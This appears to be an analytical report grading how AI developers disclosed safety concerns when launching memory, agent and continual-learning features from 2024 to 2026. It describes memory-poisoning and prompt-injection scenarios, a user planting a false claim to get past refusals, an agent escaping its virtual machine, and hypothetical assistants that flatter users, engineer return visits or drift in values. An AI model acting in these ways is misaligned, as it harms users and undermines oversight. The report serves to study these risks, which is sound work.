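# What AI Developers Say About Safety When They Announce Memory, Agents and Continual Learning, 2024 to 2026

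## Memory, agents and continual learning, and the safety questions they raise

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the developer then freezes them, tests the model and releases it. Until 2024, an assistant starting a new conversation usually had no information from the user's earlier ones. Between 2024 and 2026, developers gave assistants memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. They also turned assistants into agents, which use tools such as a browser, files and email to take actions over many steps, with little direction at each step, and they began to announce systems that keep learning after release.

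A fault in a system that persists beyond a single answer can return the next week, or grow. One would expect developers to discuss privacy when they announce such products, since some of them remember people. It is less obvious whether they also discussed what goals a system learns when its effects extend beyond one conversation, how an assistant's character might slowly change, or who checks on it from week to week. Those questions depend on what the systems retain.

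### What survives the end of a session

A session is one conversation, or one agent task, from its start until the system closes its context. The context is the text the model can draw on during the session: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents and tool results, and the model's own replies so far. Afterwards the model no longer has that context, and its weights are unchanged. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for programmers, says that when a session ends "any state the agent built up is gone". A forum essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, compares this with anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The developer may well keep the transcript on a server, but it does not affect the next session unless something puts it, or a summary of it, back into the context. Memory features do this in three main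 ways.

The simplest kind of memory is a list of saved facts about a user that the assistant reads in later sessions. OpenAI announced such a list for ChatGPT in February 2024. The programmer Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, got the assistant to print its hidden instructions and found a tool called "bio". The model sends a note to this tool, and the system adds the note to the context of later conversations. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March and the model saves it, the note will be in context when the user starts a new conversation about birthday cakes in June. OpenAI warned in its own *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it.

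In background memory synthesis, an automatic process reads past chats and writes an evolving summary of the user, without anything having to be noted at the time. OpenAI's June 2026 launch post, *Dreaming*, is named after the company's term for this process. A user can usually trace a saved memory to a remark, but a summary is harder to trace because it is inferred from many remarks. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary shown to the user can also omit details and sources that the assistant can use.

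Agents can also write files for themselves. In September 2025, Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude create, read, edit and delete files in a directory that persists between conversations. The instructions in Anthropic's *Memory tool* tell the model to check that directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment. For a software project that runs over many sessions, the same page recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a checklist, and that each later session start by reading them and end by updating them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, separates instructions that the user writes from notes that Claude writes after corrections. Both load at the start of every conversation and are "context, not enforced configuration", which means they influence what the model does but cannot compel it.

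In all these cases the model stays the same and only the text it reads changes. Continual learning changes the model's weights after release, based on what it encounters in use. Another name for it, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, is "test-time training". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. If CodeBot's weights are frozen, a user's rejection of a suggestion changes nothing until the developer collects such feedback and trains, tests and releases a new version. With continual learning, the rejection itself changes the weights, and after six months users are working with a model that nobody has tested. An operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove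 a harmful pattern from the weights. The weights that continual learning changes also hold the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proves that tests based only on a model's answers cannot distinguish a model that will stay safe after an update from one in which a single harmless update will trigger hidden bad behaviour. The paper also presents language models that pass the standard tests and then fail in this way, but it does not establish how common such models are.

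Writers disagree about what counts as continual learning. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) apply the term to a frozen model paired with a store of plain-language rules, which the system distilled from its successes, failures and corrections. Success rates rose as the store filled. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of forum essays from 2026, counts any persistent update during deployment, including a file of notes for a coding agent. This broad definition makes sense. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) traces how capability has moved out of the weights into external memory and the context, and the experiments in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) suggest that a model needs new weights to handle some changes in the world but can handle others with outside scaffolding.

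A company that announces "continual learning" may mean either that the model reads stored notes or that its weights change. For questions of safety, it helps to call stored notes "memory" and reserve "continual learning" for changes to the weights, because a person can open a notes file, read it and delete a line, which they can't do with weights.

### Six concerns

An assistant with memory can expose sensitive data even when nobody steals it. For example, a user might mention a miscarriage while asking for help with a sick-leave letter. Months later, the assistant might bring it up while helping the user plan a team dinner, with colleagues looking at the same screen. Attackers can also steal the data. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites work in which attackers extracted private data from an agent's memory without any access to its inner workings.

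Memory also creates security risks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, to make it act against its user. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into the assistant's memory, where it affects later sessions. For example, an agent might read a page of hotel reviews in which invisible text tells it to remember a new account number for the user's landlord. If the agent saves the number, it may use it when the user later tells it to pay the rent. Kasneci and Kasneci call such memory "silently authoritative" because the system later treats a stray remark as established knowledge, and a temporary failure becomes a lasting one.

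An assistant can also harm its own user without an attacker being involved. One way is through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. For example, a man wants to put his savings into a café and bristles at the assistant's first criticism. The assistant stores that he prefers encouragement and praises every later draft of his business plan. If he also stops asking his accountant, he has become dependent on the assistant. Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" for the general pattern, a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. The gap grows most easily when the system is fluent and usually right.

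A horizon-extending incentive is a reward or selection pressure that shapes how a system behaves in one session based on outcomes in later sessions. For example, if a developer rewards an AI language tutor for the number of lessons a pupil takes each month, the tutor may earn the most reward by leaving each lesson slightly unfinished so that the pupil comes back.

Persona drift is a gradual change in an assistant's character, values or manner away from what its developer trained and tested. In the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, CodeBot refuses some requests at first. Users push back, many of them with good reasons, and if its weights are updated according to user satisfaction, CodeBot becomes less likely to refuse. Stored text alone may cause similar drift, without any change to the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay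 in the forum series, points out that a model's conclusions used to disappear when the chat ended. An agent with memory can save a new interpretation of its duties and load it in later sessions. According to the essay, the danger is much greater when updates are unbounded and nobody can read them. This is an advantage of storing memory as text, which people can read.

The last concern is cross-session oversight, which means monitoring, testing or correcting behaviour over several sessions instead of one response or one conversation. Suppose an employee asks the company's agent on Monday for a list of servers, on Wednesday for those without recent updates, and on Friday for a script that connects to them. A filter that checks one session at a time lets all three requests through. Some products keep the records needed to check across sessions. Anthropic's memory stores keep a version of every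 change for at least thirty days, and according to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the log shows which agent and which session a memory came from, though somebody still has to read it. Testing before release is also difficult because testers can invent a large memory but will struggle to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real use.

### How later sessions come to count

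Of the six, the incentive is the hardest to spot in a product description, and a small sum shows where it comes from. Let R1 be the reward that a system earns in the present session, R2 the reward in the next, and so on. A one-session objective counts only R1. A several-session objective counts

R1 + gR2 + g²R3 + …

where g, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later sessions. The horizon is the stretch of future time whose outcomes count. With g = 0 it ends with the present session, and it lengthens as g approaches 1.

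This example compares two possible answers to the same question, using invented numbers. It counts only two sessions, sets g = 1, and gives a return visit a value of 10.

| | Worth now | Chance that the user returns | Expected worth of the return | One-session total | Two-session total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Answer B | 8 | 0.6 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

A scores higher than B under the one-session objective, 10 to 8, but B scores higher under the two-session objective, 14 to 13. The order changes when 8 + 6g exceeds 10 + 3g, which happens when g is greater than two thirds. The totals don't explain why people come back after B. B might set a learner an exercise and offer to look over the result, or it might flatter people or hold back the useful half of an answer. Training on the two-session total reinforces whichever behavior brings people back.

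The incentive to encourage another visit comes from what the developer rewards, and memory does not appear in the sum. Memory gives the assistant a way to act across sessions. With a stored note, it can raise unfinished business next time, which may make another visit more likely. But the note gains the assistant nothing if its objective covers only one session, however large its memory. With a two-session objective, the assistant does better with B even if it has no memory, because the answer's effect on the user carries over to the next session.

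*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) formalised this worry. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its readers easier to predict. In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Hidden incentives are a concern because a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal them.

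They showed this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point in the present round and gains a full point in the next. They set the discount factor to zero, so that only the present round should matter and the agent should always defect, and ordinary learners did. Then they added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate gained points from their own previous round, so they scored well and were copied. In large populations cooperation often prevailed, although each learner's own objective still covered only the present round. Cooperation in this test stands for any investment in the future that the designer meant to rule out. The agent had no memory and could not observe earlier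 rounds. The environment carried the effect forward, as a returning user does.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs even with the discount at zero and no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy the problem by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This reduced cooperation in the dilemma to nearly the ordinary level. It did not work in a simulated news service, where the outer loop had raised accuracy and also pushed readers' interests further from where they began.

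These are toy environments, and the news service was designed to let recommendations change readers, so the results don't measure how language models behave. But effects on later sessions could influence an assistant's development by the same route. A developer might grade each of the assistant's answers only on its own merits, then choose between candidate versions by the share of users still active after thirty days. That choice would be an outer loop. An assurance that training uses only one-session rewards would therefore be incomplete, because it wouldn't cover how the company picks the version it ships.

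### How far a document goes

On any one of these concerns, a developer's document can stand at one of five steps:

- *silent*: the developer writes nothing about the concern;
- *named*: the developer mentions it, or offers a control for it, and goes no further;
- *reasoned*: the developer explains how the harm would arise;
- *tested*: the developer reports a test aimed at the concern, with a result;
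- *decisive*: the concern changed what the developer released, through a delay, a restriction, a default setting or a missing feature.

A document gets the highest step that its wording supports. It can reach the top step without a test, since a company may hold a feature back on a hunch. The scale grades only what developers made public, so a developer that says nothing may still have done a lot of unpublished work. A poor test still counts as a test. Suppose a fictional company launches a memory feature with the following statements.

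| Concern | What the company writes | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and sensitive data | In trials the assistant stored health details that users had mentioned in passing, so health notes are off at launch. | Decisive |
| Security | We tried to plant false notes through 500 web pages, and 12 got into memory. | Tested |
| Harm to the user | An assistant that remembers what pleases people may agree with them too readily. | Reasoned |
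| Horizon-extending incentives | Our testers came back twice as often. | Silent |
| Persona drift | We want your assistant to keep its character over time. | Named |
| Cross-session oversight | We scan every reply for violations of our policies. | Silent |

The company evidently measures return visits, but it doesn't indicate whether it uses them in training or in choosing a model. Scanning is a form of oversight, but it covers only one reply at a time.

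How much an omission matters depends on the kind of document. The people who build and market a product write its launch posts to win users, and few readers expect an analysis of threats there. Help pages explain a product's settings to users. Developer documentation is for programmers who build on a system, and it includes the safeguards they must supply themselves. Research and safety staff write the system card, which the developer publishes at release to describe a model or product's safety tests and safeguards. An omission there matters more, because the card is meant to report on testing. Risk reports, also written by research and safety staff, argue at greater length about whether the company's models could cause severe harm and why it judges the risk acceptable. Post-mortems follow a failure, and the staff who dealt with it can describe causes that nobody considered at launch. Executives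 often use interviews and essays to talk about products that do not exist yet, so their statements are a good guide to ambitions but a weak one to safeguards.

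## Launch posts for memory features

When OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT on 13 February 2024, its announcement included two sentences about safety. Over the next two and a half years, OpenAI and its competitors built memory features that drew on far more of a user's life, but in most of their launch posts they disclosed no more about safety than OpenAI had in the first. Nearly every developer lets users turn memory off and delete memories, but these controls count only as naming privacy on the five-step scale. A protective default or a restriction counts as decisive only if the developer connects it with a concern, because companies also hold features back for cost or legal reasons, or because the software isn't ready.

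### From saved facts to whole chat histories

Most of OpenAI's February 2024 post describes conveniences. In one example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for a birthday card. Late in the post, under the heading "Evolving our privacy and safety standards", OpenAI acknowledges "additional privacy and safety considerations", such as what type of information the assistant should remember. It says it is taking steps to "assess and mitigate biases" and to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user asks it to.

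This report classes privacy as a decisive concern in OpenAI's post on ChatGPT's memory because of what the post says about health details. If a user mentions diabetes while asking for a recipe, ChatGPT could suggest better recipes later by remembering it, but OpenAI didn't want it to save such details by default. OpenAI gave up some usefulness for privacy. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI wrote only that it was "taking steps" and didn't report how often ChatGPT saved health details anyway. The post also mentions bias without explaining how a memory could cause it. OpenAI may have had in mind an assistant that stores a user's religion or nationality and then answers ordinary questions differently, which would harm the user.

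In the same post, OpenAI told individual users that it might train its models on their memories unless they opted out, and promised business customers that it would not train on theirs. It presented such training as a choice about data and did not discuss what the training might teach a model. When OpenAI opened memory to free and business users in September 2024, it responded to feedback from the trial by adding a notice that appears whenever ChatGPT updates its memory.

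Meta followed in January 2025 with *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant*. One sentence in the post covers limits, saying that Meta AI remembers things only from one-to-one chats and that users can delete its memories at any time. Leaving out group chats may protect people who never chose to talk to an assistant, but the post mentions privacy without giving a reason for the limit. Its main example is a parent looking for a weekend activity. The assistant suggests a concert based on the home location in the parent's Facebook profile, recently watched clips of country singers and a memory of a partner and two young children. Meta described this as extending to the assistant the personalisation that already drives its content recommendations. Krueger and colleagues used a news recommender to show how a system can score better by changing its readers. Meta did not disclose whether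 it also scores the assistant on what people click or how often they return.

In April 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *Your AI Companion* that the assistant Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". He expected as many different Copilots as there are users, each with its own style. The post includes a sentence on safety, which says that Copilot "prioritizes security and privacy" and has a dashboard where users can choose what it remembers. Nobody can have tested every version of an assistant whose character differs with each user, but Microsoft presented this variety as an attraction and set out no limits to it. In May, Microsoft (2025) promoted the memory feature as part of a companion that "helps you feel understood and seen". It explained how to switch the feature off but did not mention people who might come to rely on that feeling.

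On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT's memory began to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved list. OpenAI announced this in a few lines at the top of the fourteen-month-old post. The lines cover user controls (two switches, and a temporary chat that doesn't use or update memory) and usefulness: "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." They mention privacy but go no further. Users who had already opted out of memory remained opted out. The older sentence about health details stayed further down the page, but OpenAI didn't explain whether it covered the new "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". The two mechanisms need different safeguards, because a model that writes notes can leave out a user's diabetes, whereas a system that reads the whole chat history still has access to that information. OpenAI also didn't explain in the update how it produced the insights.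 In June 2026 it explained that this had been the first version of dreaming, its background memory synthesis.

A week later xAI gave its chatbot Grok a memory and announced it in short posts on the social network X. The posts addressed privacy by offering users control. "Memories are transparent," the company wrote, according to eWeek, and users could "choose what to forget". MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025) reports that telling Grok to forget a chat did not delete it from the user's history, and that people in the European Union and the United Kingdom could not use the feature yet. Data-protection law is an obvious possible reason for the regional restriction, but that is a guess, so the restriction can't be counted as a decision about privacy.

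Microsoft added memory to its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in July 2025. According to the company's blog post *Introducing Copilot Memory* (alliparrett, 2025), Copilot saves something only when there is "a clear intent to remember". It saves a user's statement that they prefer Python for data science, but not a request for Python code. The feature was on by default, and both users and administrators could switch it off. Companies could also search the stored memories with Microsoft's eDiscovery tool, which finds records for legal disputes and investigations. The post therefore describes a form of cross-session oversight, since someone other than the user can review what has built up over many sessions. Agents had no access to memory at launch. Microsoft didn't explain why, and the reason may have been caution or just scheduling.

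The rule about clear intent soon covered only some of the information Copilot used. Microsoft's *MC1158329* (2025), a notice to administrators, describes a version that personalises answers using chat history, which people create without intending it to be remembered. Microsoft scheduled the general release for mid-September 2026.

### The autumn of 2025

Google launched its own memory feature for the Gemini app on 13 August 2025 and switched it on by default. Until then, only subscribers had something similar, and they had to ask for it, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025). Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* is entirely about control over data and mentions no safety concern other than privacy. It introduces a temporary chat that Google keeps for up to 72 hours and doesn't use for personalisation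 or training, and recommends it for "private questions", among other uses. Users have to remember to open a temporary chat before they type such a question. When Google extended the memory setting to all Gemini users in Canada in 2026, it was again on by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.

On 2 September 2025, the French company Mistral AI reported in *Le Chat. Custom MCP connectors. Memories* that the memory of its assistant, Le Chat, scored high in evaluations that included "avoiding forbidden or sensitive inferences". This is a more demanding aim than leaving out sensitive remarks, because a memory system could infer and store something the user never mentioned. If a user asks about nausea one week and wig shops the next, for example, the system could record that they have cancer. The post rates as "tested" because Mistral reported a privacy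 test and a result, though it described the result only as "high". Mistral also warns in its documentation that Le Chat may store health details if a user types them in, according to Briefly's *Mistral AI's Le Chat can now remember your conversations*.

Mistral AI's companion piece, *Make Memory work for you* (2025), quoted a user who wanted "a hammer, not a friend". The company promised to show when an answer draws on memory and to link to the source. Its pitch was nearly the opposite of Microsoft's. The links would let a user notice a false or outdated memory when it distorts an answer. Mistral justified them in terms of trust and focus, and did not discuss dependence or hostile content.

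Anthropic first offered memory to a narrower group of users, customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, in *Bringing memory to Claude* (11 September 2025). "Memory introduces new safety considerations", the company wrote, so it had designed the feature for work, "while avoiding sensitive conversations and topics". It planned to keep testing before expanding access. Each project got a separate memory, which Anthropic called a "safety guardrail" because a confidential discussion in one project would not turn up in another. The company did not list the new safety considerations, but it took definite steps on privacy by restricting the audience and the subject matter, and it gave sensitivity as a reason.

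Six weeks later, on 23 October, Anthropic opened memory to individual subscribers and added a paragraph at the top of the same post. Before this rollout, Anthropic wrote, it had tested memory on "sensitive wellbeing-related topics and edge cases". It named three questions, which invented cases can make concrete:

- Could memory reinforce harmful patterns in conversations? Suppose that a user with an eating disorder talks about calories every evening. If Claude stores the target weight as a preference, it may begin each new conversation by helping the user towards it.
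- Could memory lead to over-accommodation? The man with the café and his much-praised business plan is a case of this.
- Could memory help people get round Claude's safeguards? On Monday a user claims to be a toxicologist. By Thursday the claim stands in Claude's memory as a plain fact, and the user asks about poisons.

In its tests, Anthropic found "areas where Claude's responses needed refinement" and made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions". It did not report how many conversations it ran, how often Claude failed before and after the adjustments, or what the adjustments were. It is also unclear whether the testers let memories build up over many sessions or wrote a memory by hand and tried it in a single session. A single-session test would miss any harm that grows slowly.

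Journalists reported Anthropic's paragraph on testing differently. Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* described a test for sycophancy and harmful conversations, and quoted the admission that responses needed refinement. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* said the tests served "to confirm that memory wouldn't reinforce harmful patterns", and left out the admission. Anthropic had described tests that found problems, but its paragraph gave so little detail that a small change in wording made it sound as if they had found none.

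The October paragraph is nonetheless decisive on harm to the user. Anthropic had promised in September to test the feature before widening access, individual subscribers waited six weeks for it, and the company changed it because of what it found. The paragraph counts as "tested" on security, since a user who plants a false claim to get past a refusal is putting hostile content into memory. Anthropic didn't mention hostile content that enters memory through documents and web pages written by strangers.

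### Email, years of conversation and an agent

In January 2026 Google let Gemini draw on a user's email and photographs. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) described standing in a tyre shop without knowing the tyre size. Gemini worked out suitable tyres from the family's road trips in Google Photos, read the number plate from a picture and found the exact version of the car in Gmail. Google left the connection to users' apps off by default and presented this as part of a design with "privacy at the center". Woodward also presented it as an advantage that Google already holds the data, so users need not send it elsewhere. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that someone who breaks into a Google account could get at information that Gemini has gathered from several services.

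Woodward acknowledged that Gemini might conclude from hundreds of golf course photographs that a user loves golf, when the user actually loves a son who plays it. Users could correct this by telling Gemini, "I don't like golf". The post links to a colleague's paper, which suggests that such corrections are less dependable. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists "overlooking corrections" among the known problems, giving the example of a user who tells the model that they don't usually eat steak and is offered a steakhouse a week later. This paper is the only launch material to report that a correction made in one session can fail in a later one, which is a problem of cross-session oversight.

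The paper also explains how memory can go wrong for the user. With "tunnel vision", the model relies too heavily on one inference, so a user who likes coffee shops and asks for a trip to Australia gets a tour of coffee shops. The model may also miss a divorce or a partner's death and suggest an anniversary dinner. This is reasoning about harm, but it leaves out flattery and dependence. Security gets less attention. Anyone can send an email, so an attacker can easily leave instructions in a mailbox for an assistant that reads it. Venkatachary wrote that Google had "done work to increase resistance to prompt injections" but reported no result.

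Woodward, in the post, and Venkatachary, in the paper, both assured users that Google doesn't train directly on their inboxes or photo libraries. Woodward described the training material as limited information, such as prompts and responses, after steps to filter or obscure personal data. Venkatachary also included the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that Gemini used in answering. A passage from an email can therefore reach the training data when Gemini uses it in an answer.

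OpenAI published its Dreaming post on 4 June 2026 (iClarified, *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT*, 2026). The new system writes what The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* calls a coherent prose profile, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI tested whether the model correctly used facts about the user when a question called for them, whether it followed preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, and whether it stayed current on questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. It compared the saved memories of 2024, the same list with the first version of dreaming in 2025, and the new system, all on its paid plans. According to The Decoder, the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5 per cent in 2024 to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. The rate for following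 preferences rose from 31.4 per cent with saved memories to 71.3 per cent with the new system, and the rate for staying current rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026.

These large gains have some bearing on safety, because a memory that still places a user in Singapore after the flight home is wrong as well as unhelpful. But all three tests measure how well ChatGPT uses stored information. OpenAI reported no test of how often ChatGPT brings up something the user would rather it hadn't, agrees too readily because of what it has stored, or accepts a false memory that somebody planted. One of OpenAI's examples of a preference is "don't bring up Stan again", and missing it would be painful if Stan had just died. The new system missed 28.7 per cent of the preferences in the test, but OpenAI did not report requests to avoid a subject separately from other preferences, such as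 tastes in food.

OpenAI's own demonstrations show how much such a profile contains. When a user asks about a work trip to Singapore, ChatGPT mentions unprompted that the user needs strong air conditioning to sleep and dislikes cramped seating when dining alone. When asked for a takeaway, it starts from the user's home neighbourhood. OpenAI presented both as better service. The post does not repeat OpenAI's 2024 promise about health details and has no passage on safety, but it does describe privacy controls. Users can correct the summary and tell ChatGPT which topics to raise and when, and OpenAI referred them to a Memory FAQ on its help site for further controls. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* mentions another privacy control, which OpenAI had released earlier and which lets users see, edit or delete the information ChatGPT used to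 personalise an answer.

OpenAI's post uses the phrase "multi-year time horizons" for the engineering problem of keeping memories fresh and correct for hundreds of millions of people over several years at a manageable cost. OpenAI had cut the computing needed for free users to about a fifth. The tests also involve time horizons in the sense that matters for incentives, because they judge the summary the background process writes now by how well later conversations go. If OpenAI picks the version of the process that scores best, results in later sessions shape what the process writes today, which fits the definition of a horizon-extending incentive. This looks harmless as long as the score depends on getting the camera right. It would be more concerning if the score were based on return visits, and OpenAI didn't discuss what else it measures when it chooses between versions.

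Anthropic's next large change came on 25 August 2026, when Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's computer or in the cloud, began sharing one memory with ordinary chat. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude by default stores nothing about health, ethnicity, religion, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. Users can allow Claude to remember these subjects, for instance so that it knows about a gluten allergy, and they then see a notice each time it saves such information. Claude never stores government identification numbers, criminal history, immigration status or anything that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic gave "your safety and privacy" as the reason, though the post sets firm rules on privacy and mentions harm to the user in passing.

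Claude's memory was now on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans, whereas ten months earlier subscribers had to opt in. For company accounts, it stayed off until an employee turned it on. Claude also now added to its memory during a conversation instead of afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* pointed out that this removes the pause in which a user might decide that the exchange wasn't worth keeping.

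Anthropic presented the link between chat and agent purely as a convenience, writing that "what comes up in Cowork carries back to chat", and its August post doesn't discuss security. The same link also allows memory poisoning. A false account number that the agent saves from a stranger's document can turn up in a chat the next day, where the user has no reason to connect it with the document. Users can read and delete every file in Claude's memory, but the notices Anthropic promised are for sensitive topics, which don't include a supplier's bank details. The Next Web noted a July finding that Cowork could read credentials on a Mac after escaping its virtual machine, and argued that a system that can act and also carries months of context differs from a chat window with a memory. OpenAI had launched its ChatGPT agent with memory switched off.

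### The posts side by side

A concern that does not appear in a row is one on which the developer was silent.

| Developer and feature | Date | Concerns raised, with the step reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, saved memories | February 2024 | Privacy: decisive. Harm to the user: named |
| Meta AI | January 2025 | Privacy: named |
| Microsoft Copilot | April 2025 | Privacy: named. Security: named |
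| OpenAI, chat history | April 2025 | Privacy: named |
| xAI, Grok | April 2025 | Privacy: named |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | July 2025 | Privacy: named. Cross-session oversight: named |
| Google, past chats in Gemini | August 2025 | Privacy: named |
| Mistral AI, Le Chat | September 2025 | Privacy: tested |
| Anthropic, Claude for work plans | September 2025 | Privacy: decisive |
| Anthropic, Claude for individuals | October 2025 | Harm to the user: decisive. Security: tested. Privacy: named |
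| Google, Personal Intelligence and its paper | January 2026 | Privacy: decisive. Harm to the user: reasoned. Security: named. Cross-session oversight: named |
| OpenAI, Dreaming | June 2026 | Privacy: named |
| Anthropic, memory shared by chat and Cowork | August 2026 | Privacy: decisive. Harm to the user: named |

The developers mention privacy in all thirteen launches, but they don't mention horizon-extending incentives or persona drift in any of them. They did not become steadily more or less open over time. OpenAI made a promise about health details when it launched its shortest memory, a list of facts, but not when it launched its most far-reaching one. Anthropic wrote most about harm to the user when it made memory available to individuals, and much less when it connected that memory to an agent.

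Developers usually answer every worry about memory by pointing to user control, which addresses some worries better than others. Someone who finds an old address in the list can delete it. But the man with the café, whose assistant has stored that he prefers encouragement, would see no reason to delete that entry, because it is accurate and he enjoys the conversations. Persona drift is even harder to correct by deleting entries, because there may be no single entry that causes it. Settings pages also don't show users what the developer rewards.

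The posts show that developers have a commercial interest in users coming back. An assistant that improves with use gives people a reason to keep using it, and, as The Next Web observed, the context it holds makes it harder to switch to a competitor. This interest doesn't prove that any company trains its models to bring users back. Mistral and Anthropic also worked against lock-in by letting users take their memories elsewhere, though Axios judged that exporting data from a chatbot is not easy in practice.

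### Whether safety belongs in other documents

A developer could object, with some justification, that this asks too much of a launch post, which is the wrong place for a page on memory poisoning. Meta's single sentence on deletion is poor evidence of what Meta tested. Anthropic probably spent weeks on the work it summarized in one paragraph in October 2025, and without that paragraph, the post would have given outsiders no sign of the work.

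But developers have used launch posts to discuss safety and report test results. OpenAI's 2024 post had a heading for safety, and its 2026 post included three evaluations across three generations of memory, along with long sample conversations about underwater flashes and Singapore. The 2026 post could also have reported how often ChatGPT mentions a topic after the user has asked it not to. The fact that launch posts are marketing explains why they have no technical argument, but not why OpenAI published test results on usefulness and none on harm.

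Google's January 2026 launch is the best case for announcing a feature in a post and covering its failures in a separate paper. The post is short and cheerful, and it links to a paper with a long list of failures. But readers who stop at the post will believe that a correction fixes the problem, because only in the paper would they learn that Gemini may overlook the correction.

The defence also holds only if another document covers the feature. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, but they often change memory between model releases. OpenAI extended memory to all past chats and then rebuilt it, and Anthropic joined it to an agent, each time as an update to an existing product. A system card written months earlier for the underlying model can hardly describe how such an update changes the model's behaviour. For their latest changes, both companies sent readers to their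 help pages instead.

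## Help pages and developer documentation

On their help pages, developers describe limits to memory controls that they leave out of their launch posts. They also rewrite these pages without announcing it, so each statement needs a date. In June 2026, 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported that, some time after its I/O conference, Google had edited a support page to say that Gemini Live, the assistant's voice mode, could now use memories of past chats. An August copy of another Google page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, still said that saved information did not work in Live.

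### OpenAI's page on memory

By late October 2026, OpenAI had retitled its Memory FAQ "Memory in ChatGPT" and rewritten it around background memory synthesis, called "improved memory" on the page. Users can find a summary of what ChatGPT knows about them in their settings. OpenAI says this summary is high-level and may omit details, including some "unsuitable for the summary", but doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. Under some answers, ChatGPT lists sources, such as an old chat or an email. OpenAI warns that these "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

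OpenAI's instructions for making ChatGPT forget something involve several steps. A user who wants it to forget a divorce, for example, must delete the saved memory and the chat that first mentioned the divorce, then look for other mentions in the summary, other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting only the chat may leave the memory in place, as OpenAI had already warned in 2024. OpenAI may also keep a log of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

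A quicker option, a button labelled "Don't mention this again", reduces references to the divorce but doesn't delete the original source. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether a detail that ChatGPT has stopped mentioning can still influence its answers. If it can, the user no longer sees the mentions that would have revealed that influence.

Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if the user turns it on again. It also doesn't stop what OpenAI calls limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. A November 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that this context can come from earlier conversations and helps ChatGPT respond more safely. A good argument for this exception is that if someone writes about suicide on Monday and asks about doses of a medicine on Thursday, a system that connects the two conversations is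 more likely to recognise the danger. This form of cross-session oversight works only if the user can't switch it off along with memory.

### Why an incomplete summary matters

An incomplete summary is a privacy problem because users don't know what the company holds about them. It is also an oversight problem, because in a personal account the user is often the only person who would notice a wrong memory. For example, ChatGPT might infer from a few anxious chats that a user can't afford any financial risk, then steer every question about work towards the safest job. If neither the summary nor the sources list that inference, the user sees the cautious advice but not the memory behind it, and so can't correct it. A hostile instruction that entered memory through an email could stay hidden in the same way.

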